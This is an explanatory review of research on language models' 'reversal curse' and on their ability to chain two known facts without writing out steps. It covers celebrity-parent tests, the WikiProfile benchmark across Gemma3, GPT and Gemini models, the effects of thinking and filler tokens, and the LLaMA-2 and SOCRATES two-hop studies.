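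Some of GPT-4's failures may have been refusals. Berglund and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and that the model may have extended this to celebrities' parents. Their prompt could also have encouraged refusals, because they instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know, and their one example of that answer was for a question about Kathy Pratt, the mother of the actor Chris Pratt. They warn that slightly different wording might have raised GPT-4's score. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-1 models had no such training and still did much worse at naming the child than the parent.

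Names can make the reverse question too hard or too easy. Many parents share their name with someone more famous. In one of Gandhi's examples, GPT-4 denied that Robert Johnson was the father of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, then explained that the father was a different Robert Johnson from the famous musician. A shared surname can make the question too easy. Given "Karen Lawrence", a model might guess Jennifer Lawrence because she is the most famous Lawrence in its training data, so some of the 33% may be correct guesses.

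Gandhi also put both names in the question, asking for example whether Craig Hemsworth was Chris Hemsworth's father, or whether Chris was Craig's child. The large difference between the two directions disappeared. GPT-4 confirmed the parent only 59% of the time and did about as well on the child, while GPT-3.5-turbo did better on the child. This resembles the multiple-choice results of Lin and colleagues, and suggests that the difficulty lies in producing the celebrity's name from the parent's. The evidence is weak, though, because the correct answer was always "yes", so the scores partly reflect how readily each model answers yes. The models also had to answer before explaining, and in 40% to 50% of the errors, the explanation contradicted the answer. For instance, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Michael Gadot was Gal Gadot's father, then named him as her father in its explanation.

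### Word order or fame?

Berglund and colleagues think the gap arises because the training text seldom puts the parent first. Texts about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her and go on to her son. A biography of Cruise may name him again after mentioning her, but this probably teaches the model little about the link from her to him, because the rest of the page already makes his name easy to predict.

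Golovneva and colleagues connect this with Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. Many facts appear only once or a handful of times even in an enormous training set. If a fact appears n times, and each mention independently has a probability q of putting the parent first, then

probability that the parent never comes first = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1, this is 90% for a single mention, 35% for ten and 0.5% for fifty. Writers often copy from existing texts, so the true figures for repeated mentions are probably higher. A larger training set would fill in the missing order for well-known families first, so a newer model could improve on those families without being better at reversal.

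An early objection to the experiment was that the asymmetry is normal, because information about celebrities is "indexed" under the celebrity. A database organised by celebrity can find Tom Cruise's mother at once, but has to search every record to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People might show the same pattern. On this view, the result reflects a sensible way of storing facts and is weak evidence about a model's ability to make inferences.

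Berglund and colleagues accept that people recall sequences better forwards than backwards, and cite research suggesting that the two kinds of recall use different mechanisms. But they know of no effect in people as stark as their result with invented facts. It's also unclear whether people would find it harder to name a celebrity from the parent than the parent from the celebrity. Someone who has seen Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name once or twice may recognise it and think of Tom Cruise, but be unable to recall it when asked who his mother is.

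Changing the order of the training text separates the two explanations more directly. If the parent's obscurity were the main obstacle, naming the child should stay harder whatever the order. Golovneva and colleagues tested this on real celebrities with the 1.4-billion-parameter models they had pretrained. Within ten attempts, the ordinary model named the correct parent 3.9% of the time and the correct child just as often. It had no gap because it had learned hardly any of the facts. The model that also trained on reversed text, with some names kept intact, found naming the child easier, scoring 10.4% for the child and 3.8% for the parent.

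When He and colleagues trained the masked diffusion model LLaDA on facts about parents and children, it also reversed them about equally well in both directions. It named the child 46.73% of the time after learning "A's parent is B", and the parent 47.85% of the time after learning "B's child is A". These results support word order as a cause of the asymmetry, although fame may still contribute in ordinary models.

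Golovneva and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve fame or privacy. In March 2024, GPT-4 could correctly continue the US national anthem from the line about the flag still being there. But when they asked it for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave the one about the rockets' red glare instead of the one about the flag. People might well make the same mistake, so the example answers the worry about refusals better than it answers the indexing objection.

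### Later models and the Tom Cruise example

A newer model may well answer "Tom Cruise" when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but an undated online lesson, Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, explains why this doesn't mean the reversal problem has gone away. People discussed the example widely online after Berglund and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, and later models trained on those discussions. A model trained on text that names Pfeiffer before Cruise can answer the question without reversing the fact. A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, reprints the example along with GPT-4's failure to answer. Other researchers have reused the celebrity data as well, so the less famous pairs may no longer be a reliable test either.

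Yang and Jia came closest to retesting this on later models, in a study of whether models take back their own wrong answers. They rebuilt the celebrity dataset to list all of each parent's children. Its questions, 1,584 for training and 800 for testing, took the form "Name a child of Joe Jackson". They used the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, but Qwen and Olmo answered too few questions correctly for Yang and Jia to build training sets for them. Because they asked only for the child, the study does not measure a reversal gap. They also tested the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but only on questions about people's professions and birthplaces.

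It does show how little a model's other knowledge affects its reverse answers. Yang and Jia picked out wrong answers that the model should have been able to reject, because its replies to separate questions about the person it had named conflicted with the original question. When the models continued writing, Llama retracted only 15% of these answers, Qwen 3% and Olmo 1.5%.

Other studies of newer models address this question less directly. *Physics of Language Models*, a set of conference slides, lists "inverse search" as a total failure for GPT-4 and Llama-3, but it covers more than celebrities and their parents. The 2026 experiments by He and colleagues and in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* do use parents and children, but they train the models on the pairs before testing them, so they measure what models learn from new text rather than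 what they could already recall. Calderon and colleagues instead test newer models in both directions on facts from Wikipedia.

### What a sound retest would need

A good retest would take its parent-child pairs from an independent source, without first checking which ones a model knows. The pairs should not come from published tests, and the parents should be obscure, with distinctive names and surnames different from their children's. The answer key should list every child of each parent. For models with public training data, researchers could also check how often each order appears. Berglund and colleagues suggest doing this with existing records of where people and things are mentioned in the training data of two older models, GPT-J and Bloom.

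Web search needs to be off, and each question needs a separate session. In a shared session, the answer to one question would put both names in the prompt for the other. The instructions and examples should treat both directions alike, and the questions should come in several wordings. It would help to count refusals separately from wrong answers. Researchers could also include invented parents with famous surnames, to see how often a model guesses the best-known person with that surname.

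The test should run with thinking both off and on. With thinking on, a model can list possible celebrities and recall each one's mother until it finds a match. This requires only direct recall, so the model could succeed without a stored link from parent to child. The *Physics of Language Models* slides describe a similar method for the Bible, where GPT-4 can use chapter and verse numbers to turn a backward search into a forward one.

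The results should fill in all four cells of the table above, including the pairs for which the model names only the child. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, a model names only the parent for 150 and only the child for 50. Its gap is 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. A test of this size would easily detect a gap like GPT-4's in 2023, but it could not reliably distinguish a 20-point gap from a 17-point gap. Measuring a gradual improvement between model generations would take several thousand pairs, and every model would have to answer the same ones.

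## Do frontier models recall facts equally well in both directions, and does thinking help?

Frontier models still do somewhat better when a question follows the order of the source text, though thinking removes much of the difference. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalls 83% of facts in the order a Wikipedia article states them and 74% in reverse. With thinking, it recalls 95% and 93%. Calderon and colleagues, who reported these figures, took their facts from an independent source, asked about each one in both directions and in more than one wording, and ran every model with and without thinking. A retest of the celebrity result would also need these features.

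### How the test works

The test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts, each linking two entities from one Wikipedia article. The direct question gives the entity that appears first in the article and asks for the other, and the reverse question does the opposite. For example, the article on the band Oasis names the band and later says that it played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

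Each fact has ten questions. Two are the encoding tasks, which supply the article up to the missing venue. Four more test knowledge without the article, asking the direct and reverse questions each in two ways, once in wording close to the article's and once in a more conversational style. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times in each setting, for a total of about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them. If a model gives c correct and i incorrect responses to question q, its grade is

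g(q) = c / (c + i)

This leaves out partly correct answers and refusals, which are rare. A fact counts as encoded if its grade is above 0.5 on either encoding task, and as known if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. A model that gets three of the questions right every time but the fourth right in only three of eight attempts does not count as knowing the fact. The requirement is looser for encoding because reproducing a fact in one suitable context is enough to show that the model has stored it.

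Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the questions and used Google Search to help discard any with more than one good answer. The researchers then checked by hand 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of sampled responses. Switching between the two wordings made no statistically significant difference in any of 104 tests, so awkward phrasing is unlikely to explain the reversal gap.

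### Scale in the Gemma3 family

The effect of scale is clearest in Google's Gemma3 models, which come in four sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% of all facts to 23%. Recall failures, where the model has encoded a fact but can't recall it, rose from 13% to 32% with thinking, and to 40% without it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling up these models increases how much they store, but doesn't necessarily make them better at accessing it.

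This seems too pessimistic about the larger models, because a model that stores more facts can have more recall failures even if it recalls a larger share of what it stores. The smallest model could answer all four questions without thinking for 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the largest could do so for 47%.

The reversal gap also narrows with size, at least among encoded facts:

| Gemma3 size | Facts encoded | Encoded facts known without thinking | Reversal gap, encoded facts | Reversal gap, all facts (estimate) |
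|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3% | 6% | 19.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 24% | 17.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 37% | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 47% | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |

In the last column, by contrast, the gap grows between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and then stays the same. The figures there are estimates of the gap across all facts, calculated by multiplying the gap among encoded facts by the share of facts encoded. This assumes that a model does equally well in both directions on the facts it has not encoded.

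The two columns differ because of how the test defines encoding. Both encoding tasks ask for the later entity, which is also the answer to the direct question, so selecting encoded facts favours those the model can recall in the direct order. The celebrity test had a similar but more extreme bias. In this test, the bias is strongest for the 1-billion model, which encoded only one fact in seven, and almost vanishes for frontier models. Some of the fall from 19 points to 10 is probably due to this weakening bias. The estimate for all facts may be too high for the small models, since they might be able to recall in reverse some facts that they failed to complete in the direct order.

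### The frontier models

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98%, so missing knowledge explains few of their errors. Without thinking, GPT-5 had encoded but did not know 34% of all the facts, and Gemini-3-Pro 26%. The table shows how often each model recalled its encoded facts in each direction. The scores with thinking are the scores without it plus the reported gains. Some gaps differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

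| Model | Direct | Reverse | Gap | Direct, thinking | Reverse, thinking | Gap, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B | 35.4% | 16.0% | 19.3 | 48.9% | 21.6% | 27.2 |
| Gemma3 4B | 54.3% | 37.0% | 17.4 | 65.2% | 46.4% | 18.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 64.6% | 53.2% | 11.5 | 76.3% | 64.0% | 12.4 |
| Gemma3 27B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 9.8 | 81.9% | 73.0% | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 62.8% | 9.4 | 85.6% | 76.7% | 8.9 |
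| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 8.5 | 92.8% | 85.6% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 64.7% | 10.6 | 91.0% | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 9.0 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 71.8% | 9.1 | 93.0% | 87.9% | 5.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0% | 66.5% | 1.5 | 86.1% | 82.1% | 4.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.0% | 76.8% | 8.2 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 5.8 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 2.2 |
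| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 5.7 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

Above the size of Gemma3 27B, the gap without thinking is no longer clearly related to model size. OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for the commercial models, but the "mini" and "Flash" versions are presumably smaller than their counterparts. The gap is one or two points narrower for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 than for their mini versions. Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash have the same gap. Gemini-2.5-Flash has a much narrower gap than Gemini-2.5-Pro, mainly because Flash does much worse on direct questions.

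Newer generations don't show a steady improvement either. The gap was 8.5 points for GPT-4.1, 9.0 for GPT-5 and 9.1 for GPT-5.2. It fell from 8.2 to 5.7 between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, but rose from 1.5 to 5.8 between the two Flash models. Differences of about a point mean little, because with about 2,000 encoded facts, the choice of facts alone would give each gap a margin of error of 1 to 3 points, depending on how often a model succeeds in one direction and fails in the other.

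Percentage points also flatter the strongest models, since a model that gets nearly everything right has no room for a large gap. An odds ratio allows for this. If D is the share recalled on direct questions and R the share on reverse ones, then

odds ratio = [D / (1 − D)] / [R / (1 − R)]

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the directions. The ratio falls from 2.9 for Gemma3 1B to 2.0 for the 4B model and 1.6 for both the 12B and 27B models. All the commercial models are between 1.5 and 1.8 except Gemini-2.5-Flash, at 1.1. Gemini-3-Pro's gap in percentage points is about half that of Gemma3 12B, but its odds ratio is almost the same (1.5 against 1.6). By this measure, the disadvantage on reverse questions shrinks as small models get larger, then barely changes up to frontier models.

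The Gemini 3 figures may not come from models with thinking fully turned off. Calderon and colleagues say they turned it off by setting the models' reasoning effort or budget to zero, but Greenblatt found no way to do so in Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon's team worked largely at Google and may have had options that outside researchers lack. If the models did some hidden reasoning, the reported gap of 5.7 points would be smaller than the true gap without thinking.

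### Recognising the answer

The gap disappears when the models choose from four answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 86.0% of direct questions and 90.7% of reverse ones, GPT-4.1 85.1% and 92.0%, and Gemini-3-Flash 96.2% and 96.0%. Across the 13 models, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine and about equally hard for the other four. Guessing explains little of this, because the order of the options changed between attempts and a model choosing at random would be right in more than half of eight attempts only about 3% of the time.

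Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. In a summary published in August 2026, they wrote that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". The multiple-choice scores show that the models have the information needed to identify the right answer, but not that a link runs from the second entity to the first.

Because the reverse question's options include the answer, a model can answer it using only the direct link. If it sees "Oasis" among four bands, it can recall where Oasis first played and check that against the question. The same strategy was possible in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, and their models scored at about chance when the training order ruled it out. WikiProfile can't show whether models rely on this strategy, because its encoding tasks test only the direct order.

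The wrong options may also be easier to reject in reverse questions. One fact in WikiProfile is that Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The direct question asks for the bassist who joined the three, and the wrong options include two of them, James Grant and Stuart Kerr. The reverse question asks for the new band, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. This is only one example, but GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on direct questions with four options (85.1%) than with none (85.9%), which suggests that some options were quite misleading. Multiple-choice scores in the two directions are therefore hard to compare.

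### What thinking changes

Thinking seems to help GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro recall facts in general, not just in reverse. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails on 17% of direct questions and 26% of reverse ones. With thinking, it gains 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, so the gap falls from 9 points to 2. These net gains amount to 71% of the direct failures and 73% of the reverse failures. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures are 66% and 65%. The gap narrows mostly because few failures of either kind remain.

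In the weaker models, thinking corrects a smaller share of reverse failures than of direct ones. It corrects 49% of direct failures and 36% of reverse failures for GPT-4.1, and 21% and 7% respectively for Gemma3 1B. The gap between direct and reverse recall widens with thinking for the three smallest Gemma3 models and for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

How a model learned to think may matter more than its size. Gemma3 and GPT-4.1 had no special training in reasoning, so the researchers prompted them to write a chain of thought. GPT-5 and the Gemini models reason by default. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have similar gaps without thinking (8.5 and 9.0 points), but thinking reduces them to 7.2 and 2.0. Training in reasoning is a more likely cause of GPT-5's smaller gap with thinking than any change in how it stores facts, since its gap without thinking is no narrower than GPT-4.1's. However, the two models differ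 in other ways, and GPT-5.2, a newer model that also reasons by default, still has a gap of 5.1 points with thinking.

Calderon and colleagues considered three ways in which thinking might help: by varying the answers, so that a right one turns up more often by chance; by letting the model infer the answer from other facts; or by helping it retrieve a fact it has already encoded. More variety can't make a model consistently right, and inference doesn't require the fact itself to be encoded. They favour retrieval because, in the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and far fewer of those that were not encoded. They add that this pattern isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

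### Why written tokens help recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what the written text contributes. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic questions, about 90% of which need a single fact. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, such as asking for the author of a book or the spouse of a person.

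The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. The advantage from reasoning often grew as k increased. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the advantage should shrink, because the model without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers. Reasoning therefore seems to let models give some answers that they would otherwise hardly ever give.

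Breaking questions into steps does not seem to be the main reason thinking helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning gained no more than simple ones. But few questions had these labels, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

To test whether extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, so the repeated phrase produced most of the single-attempt gain.

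Part of that benefit could come simply from running the model in reasoning mode, which its training may have favoured. A version with "Let me think." written only once controlled for this, and it did consistently worse than the repeated version. The extra length therefore helped. A model computes something at every token it reads or writes, so even empty text gives it more room to work before it answers. There was a limit, however. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never fully matched real reasoning on the measure that covers many attempts. (Researchers have also tried filler on multi-hop questions.)

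The content of the reasoning matters as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, removed any that merely repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Filler of the same length did considerably worse. The remaining facts still helped when the researchers removed every one that mentioned the right answer, even in an unrelated context.

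For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings. With reasoning off again, it correctly named Birendra when given the related facts, even without the statement that identified him as the tenth king. When given filler instead of those facts, it named the seventh king.

This way of recalling facts is risky because the model may write down false ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checkable intermediate facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

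### A closed gap or another route?

Gekhman and colleagues' experiments explain why thinking helps recall in general. They did not compare direct and reverse questions, but their results suggest how thinking could help with reversal. The reasoning they examined tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search, and it seldom contained logical derivations. A model could find Oasis by going through Manchester bands one at a time, and the same direct-recall search would work for celebrities and their mothers.

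Such a search would also fit the finding that thinking mainly recovers encoded facts, because a model can confirm that Oasis is the right candidate only if it has encoded where Oasis first played. So we can't tell from this result whether thinking strengthens a weak reverse link or carries out a search that doesn't need one.

On either account, most of the frontier models in the study still do 6 to 9 points worse on reverse questions when they must answer immediately, and their much better scores with thinking depend on what they write first. The filler result complicates this a little, because it shows that some of the benefit of written reasoning comes from internal computation. A useful test would be to give a model reverse questions with only filler before the answer. If the gap closed, the model would be finding the reverse answer internally, though it might still be searching through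 candidates.

### What the 9-point gap can't tell us

In WikiProfile, "direct" means the order in which one Wikipedia article states a fact. Other texts may state the same fact in the opposite order. For instance, a history of the Boardwalk club could mention the venue first and then Oasis. Such texts could matter a lot. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical in controlled experiments on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and their relations.

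Suppose that a share m of the facts has appeared in both orders and shows no gap, while the rest has appeared only in the direct order. Then

overall gap = (1 − m) × gap on facts seen in one order

GPT-5's 9-point gap could mean that it cannot reverse facts that appeared in only one order in its training data, or that it has only fairly mild difficulty doing so. If it recalled 83% of these facts directly and could reverse none of them, they would need to make up only about 11% of all the facts tested to produce the gap. If they made up half, the gap on them would be 18 points. Only a search of the training data could show which is closer to the truth. Even a model with no gap might have stored each direction separately, as the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied seem to have done.

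The reverse questions also contain clues that can make them easier. One direct question asks where the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered (the 18th Rome Film Festival). Many films could have premiered there, so the reverse question adds that Paola Cortellesi directed the film. A model could then answer from facts it learned about Cortellesi, without using the festival. The answer to a reverse question is also often the subject of the article, which may be better known than the date, number or minor figure that a direct question asks for. Both features would tend to make the measured gap too small.

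For these reasons, the drop from GPT-4's results in 2023 to GPT-5's 9 points does not measure progress. The celebrity test also used different facts, selected its pairs based on GPT-4's own direct answers, and required only one correct answer in ten, while WikiProfile requires more than half. Comparing the models would require testing GPT-4 on the WikiProfile questions or GPT-5 on the celebrity ones.

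## Did the larger models of 2022 to 2024 chain two known facts more often?

Larger models chained two known facts only slightly more often, unless they could write out the steps. They answered more two-hop questions, but largely because they knew more of the single facts. When researchers counted only the questions whose two facts a model already knew, they found little or no benefit from size. The pessimistic view of scaling comes from this finding and rests on three studies.

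### The finding on GPT-3

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They also asked for each fact separately to measure the compositionality gap. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this gap with a model that correctly states when a celebrity was born and died but gets their age at death wrong.

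One of the question sets, Compositional Celebrities, contains 8,693 questions of 17 types. About three-quarters link a celebrity to a fact about their country, such as its capital, currency or telephone code. The rest link a celebrity to a fact about a year, such as that year's US president or Nobel laureate in literature.

As the GPT-3 models got larger, they improved faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the gap between them did not shrink. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) concludes from this that reasoning ability does not depend on a model's size. That conclusion is too broad, since the result covers only one kind of question and one family of models. Two-hop accuracy could also still improve despite the gap, because the larger models knew more of the single facts.

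Press and colleagues also introduced self-ask, a prompt that gets the model to write a follow-up question and answer it before continuing. If asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model would first write a question about who sang it, answer "Stevie Wonder", and then ask who his mother is. A search engine can also answer the follow-up questions. According to the same survey, self-ask did a few percentage points better than ordinary chain of thought on three multi-hop benchmarks. As with any chain of thought, the improvement is little evidence that a model can chain facts without writing out the steps.

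*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still cites the GPT-3 result as evidence of a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them.

### Two hops inside LLaMA-2

A constant gap doesn't show which step fails. In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for each step separately inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as prompts about the mother of a song's singer or the birthplace of a novel's author.

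For the first hop, they took the model's internal vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to write something at that point. If x is the vector in a given layer, then

recall(x) = log of the probability of "Stevie" in softmax(W · LayerNorm(x))

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The researchers then changed either the song to "Thriller" or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer referred to Wonder. The model passed if the original phrase gave a higher recall score than the altered one. A model that never made the first hop would pass about half the time.

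For the second hop, they pushed the vector slightly in the direction that most increases recall of Wonder, replacing x with x + α∇recall(x). They then checked whether the model's response to the two-hop prompt moved closer to its response to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p and q as the model's next-token probabilities after the two prompts, and H as cross-entropy, they measured

consistency = −½ [H(p, q) + H(q, p)]

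The model passed if consistency rose as α increased from zero. Chance is again 50%, and an untrained network scored about that. The table gives the pass rate for whichever layer scored highest.

| LLaMA-2 size | First hop, different song or other item | First hop, different relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

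Larger models make the first hop more often, but not the second. The pass rates overstate how often the models make either hop, because a model would pass 50% of the prompts by chance. If a model makes a hop on a share f of the prompts and passes half of the rest by luck, its pass rate is f + (1 − f)/2. On that assumption, the largest model makes the first hop on 52% to 56% of prompts and the second on 22%.

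The results for both hops together are less clear. A model would pass 25% of the time by chance. When the researchers changed the song or other item, the smallest model passed 46% of the time, and the larger models did no better. When they changed the relation, the pass rate rose from 38% for the smallest model to 43% for the largest.

Pass rates for some types of fact were much higher than the average. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues counted a type as strong evidence of latent chaining if the model passed both tests on more than 64% of its prompts. On the item-changing version, 12 of the 52 types met this standard in the largest model, compared with 7 in the smallest and 3 in the middle one. Questions about the national anthem of the country with a given capital met the standard in all three models, on both versions of the test. Yet for the second hop alone, the number of types with a pass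 rate above 80% fell from 10 in the smallest model to 7 in the middle one and 5 in the largest. Figures for single types are less reliable than the averages, because some types had fewer than 50 prompts.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues suggest that the lack of progress on the second hop could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in GPT-3. This is plausible, but a tiny change in the right direction counts as a pass in their tests even if the model's answer stays the same, so the tests don't measure whether the model answers correctly. They also examine one layer at a time and may miss other ways of combining the facts.

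### A test without shortcuts

Neither study ruled out shortcuts. In November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues released SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to prevent them.

They started with about 100,000 candidate questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched six public training corpora containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped a question if any name for its first item appeared in the same document as any name for its answer. This left about 32,000 questions, which they cut further because most of them used a year to link the two facts. The search can't rule out that a commercial model saw the first item and the answer together, since its training data are private.

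The researchers also filtered out likely guesses. A model can guess that the University of Washington is in the United States, so they dropped questions where another model could work out the country from the name alone. They also tested each model on prompts with the key information missing. Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the winner of the physics prize for 1921, the year Turid Balke was born, but it gave the same answer when the prompt included no person or year, so that answer would not count. They excluded replies in which the model wrote the bridge entity first, too.

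They tested 41 models from nine families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, but each combined fewer than one in ten of the pairs of facts it knew. Their scores depended enormously on the type of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

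(The remaining 91 questions go through cities or universities, too few to give reliable scores.)

Qwen 2 72B, for example, could name the anthem of the country (Cambodia) where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located. It could also give the year Nyenrode Business University was founded, 1946, and the winner of the 1946 Nobel Prize in Literature, Hermann Hesse. But when asked who won the prize in the year Nyenrode was founded, it answered Albert Camus.

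The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions link their two facts through a year. If half had used countries and half years, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. With the mix of questions in Compositional Celebrities, it would have scored about 65%, assuming that it handled those questions as well as the ones in SOCRATES. An overall score for latent composability therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

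The success with countries seems real. When Yang, Kassner and colleagues also removed country questions whose first item and answer appeared together in Google Search results, composability fell by only 3% in relative terms, on average across the five models with enough questions left. But the success is narrow, because 123 of the 166 country questions ask about national anthems.

They tentatively suggest that training text combines facts about countries more often, which gives models practice in chaining them. They did not test this, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports evidence consistent with it. Its models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they failed when one question combined the two.

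### Larger models, with and without written steps

To measure the effect of size fairly, Yang, Kassner and colleagues compared models from the same family only on questions for which all of them had learned both facts. The larger model did better in every family, but not by much. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, or 118 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 questions. The comparison also included Mistral models with 12, 22 and 123 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion.

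The researchers call the improvement marginal. It is small in percentage points, but GPT-4o's overall score was only 7.6%, and a few points matter more when scores are that low. If GPT-4o scored about the same on the shared questions, GPT-4o mini must have scored around 1%, and the larger model combined known facts several times as often. However, the shared questions concern better-known facts, so both scores may have been higher and the ratio smaller.

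With chain of thought, GPT-4o's composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Model size helped much more when models could write out the steps, and the type of bridge entity mattered far less. Models answered hardly any questions correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it.

The benefit of chain of thought seems to come from writing down the bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1% when the researchers told it to think step by step internally and pointed out which intermediate fact it needed. In 96% of its failures with chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge entity.

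### How shortcuts affect the trend

Shortcuts can make larger models look better at chaining than they are. Compositional Celebrities includes 468 questions that ask for the capital of a celebrity's country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched the public corpus Dolma and found the celebrity and the capital together in at least one document for all 468. A British actor's name may appear near "London" because of film premieres or theatre work, and a model could learn that link without using the actor's nationality. The celebrity and the answer appeared together for only 96 of the 468 questions asking for the country's name in Urdu, and for 85% of questions across the whole set.

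Such links inflate a score in the same way as lucky guesses. Suppose a small model and a larger one both answer 10% of the questions about capitals by chaining two facts. If the small one has also learned a direct link to the right answer for 10% of the rest, and the larger one for 25%, they score 19% and 33%. The larger model is no better at chaining and scores higher only because it has learned more links. Without these shortcuts, both would score 10%.

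Shortcuts can also hide progress. Suppose both models have learned the link for 80% of the remaining questions, and the larger model composes the answers to 30% of the others while the smaller one composes 10%. Their scores are then 86% and 82%, so a 20-point gain in composition raises the score by only 4 points. Some links also lead to wrong answers, for instance when an actor works mostly outside their own country.

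Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured how much shortcuts raise scores, but not how they change the trend with model size. They built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards. On average, models scored about three times as high on it as on SOCRATES. Guessing and replies that gave the bridge entity first also contributed to this difference, so shared documents account for only part of it.

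Larger models generally remember more, so shortcuts would probably have narrowed the gap as GPT-3 models grew. The gap stayed the same, which suggests that latent chaining improved little, unless even the small models had already learned most of the useful shortcuts.

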